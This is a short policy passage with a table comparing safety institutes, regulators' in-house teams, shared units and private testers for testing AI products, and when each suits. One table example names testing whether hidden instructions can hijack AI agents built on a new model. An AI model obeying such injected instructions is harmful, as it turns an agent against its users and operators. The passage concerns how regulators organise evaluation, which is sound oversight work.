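| Arrangement | Better choice when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | The question concerns a frontier model, and one answer serves several regulators | Whether hidden instructions can hijack agents built on a new model |
| Regulator's own team | Cases are frequent and depend on sector knowledge | A medicines regulator that assesses 20 AI products a year |
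| Separate shared unit | Several regulators each have a few product tests a year | Tests of recruitment, energy and housing tools |
| Private testers | The need is occasional, the question is clear and the tester has no stake in the result | A one-off test of a bank's chatbot |

An institute is also a good place to test products if it has staff whom managers can't reassign, regulators control their own questions and results, and confidentiality terms let it share its findings. Without those conditions, a regulator with an urgent licensing decision would do better to hire a private tester than to wait for the institute.

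A large regulator could combine these arrangements by employing two or three testers who know its sector, getting warnings about underlying models from the institute, and hiring a company when several applications arrive at once. A small regulator with one AI case a year can't keep even one tester busy, so it gains the most from a shared unit. It still needs someone who can explain to the testers what a harmful result would look like in its field.
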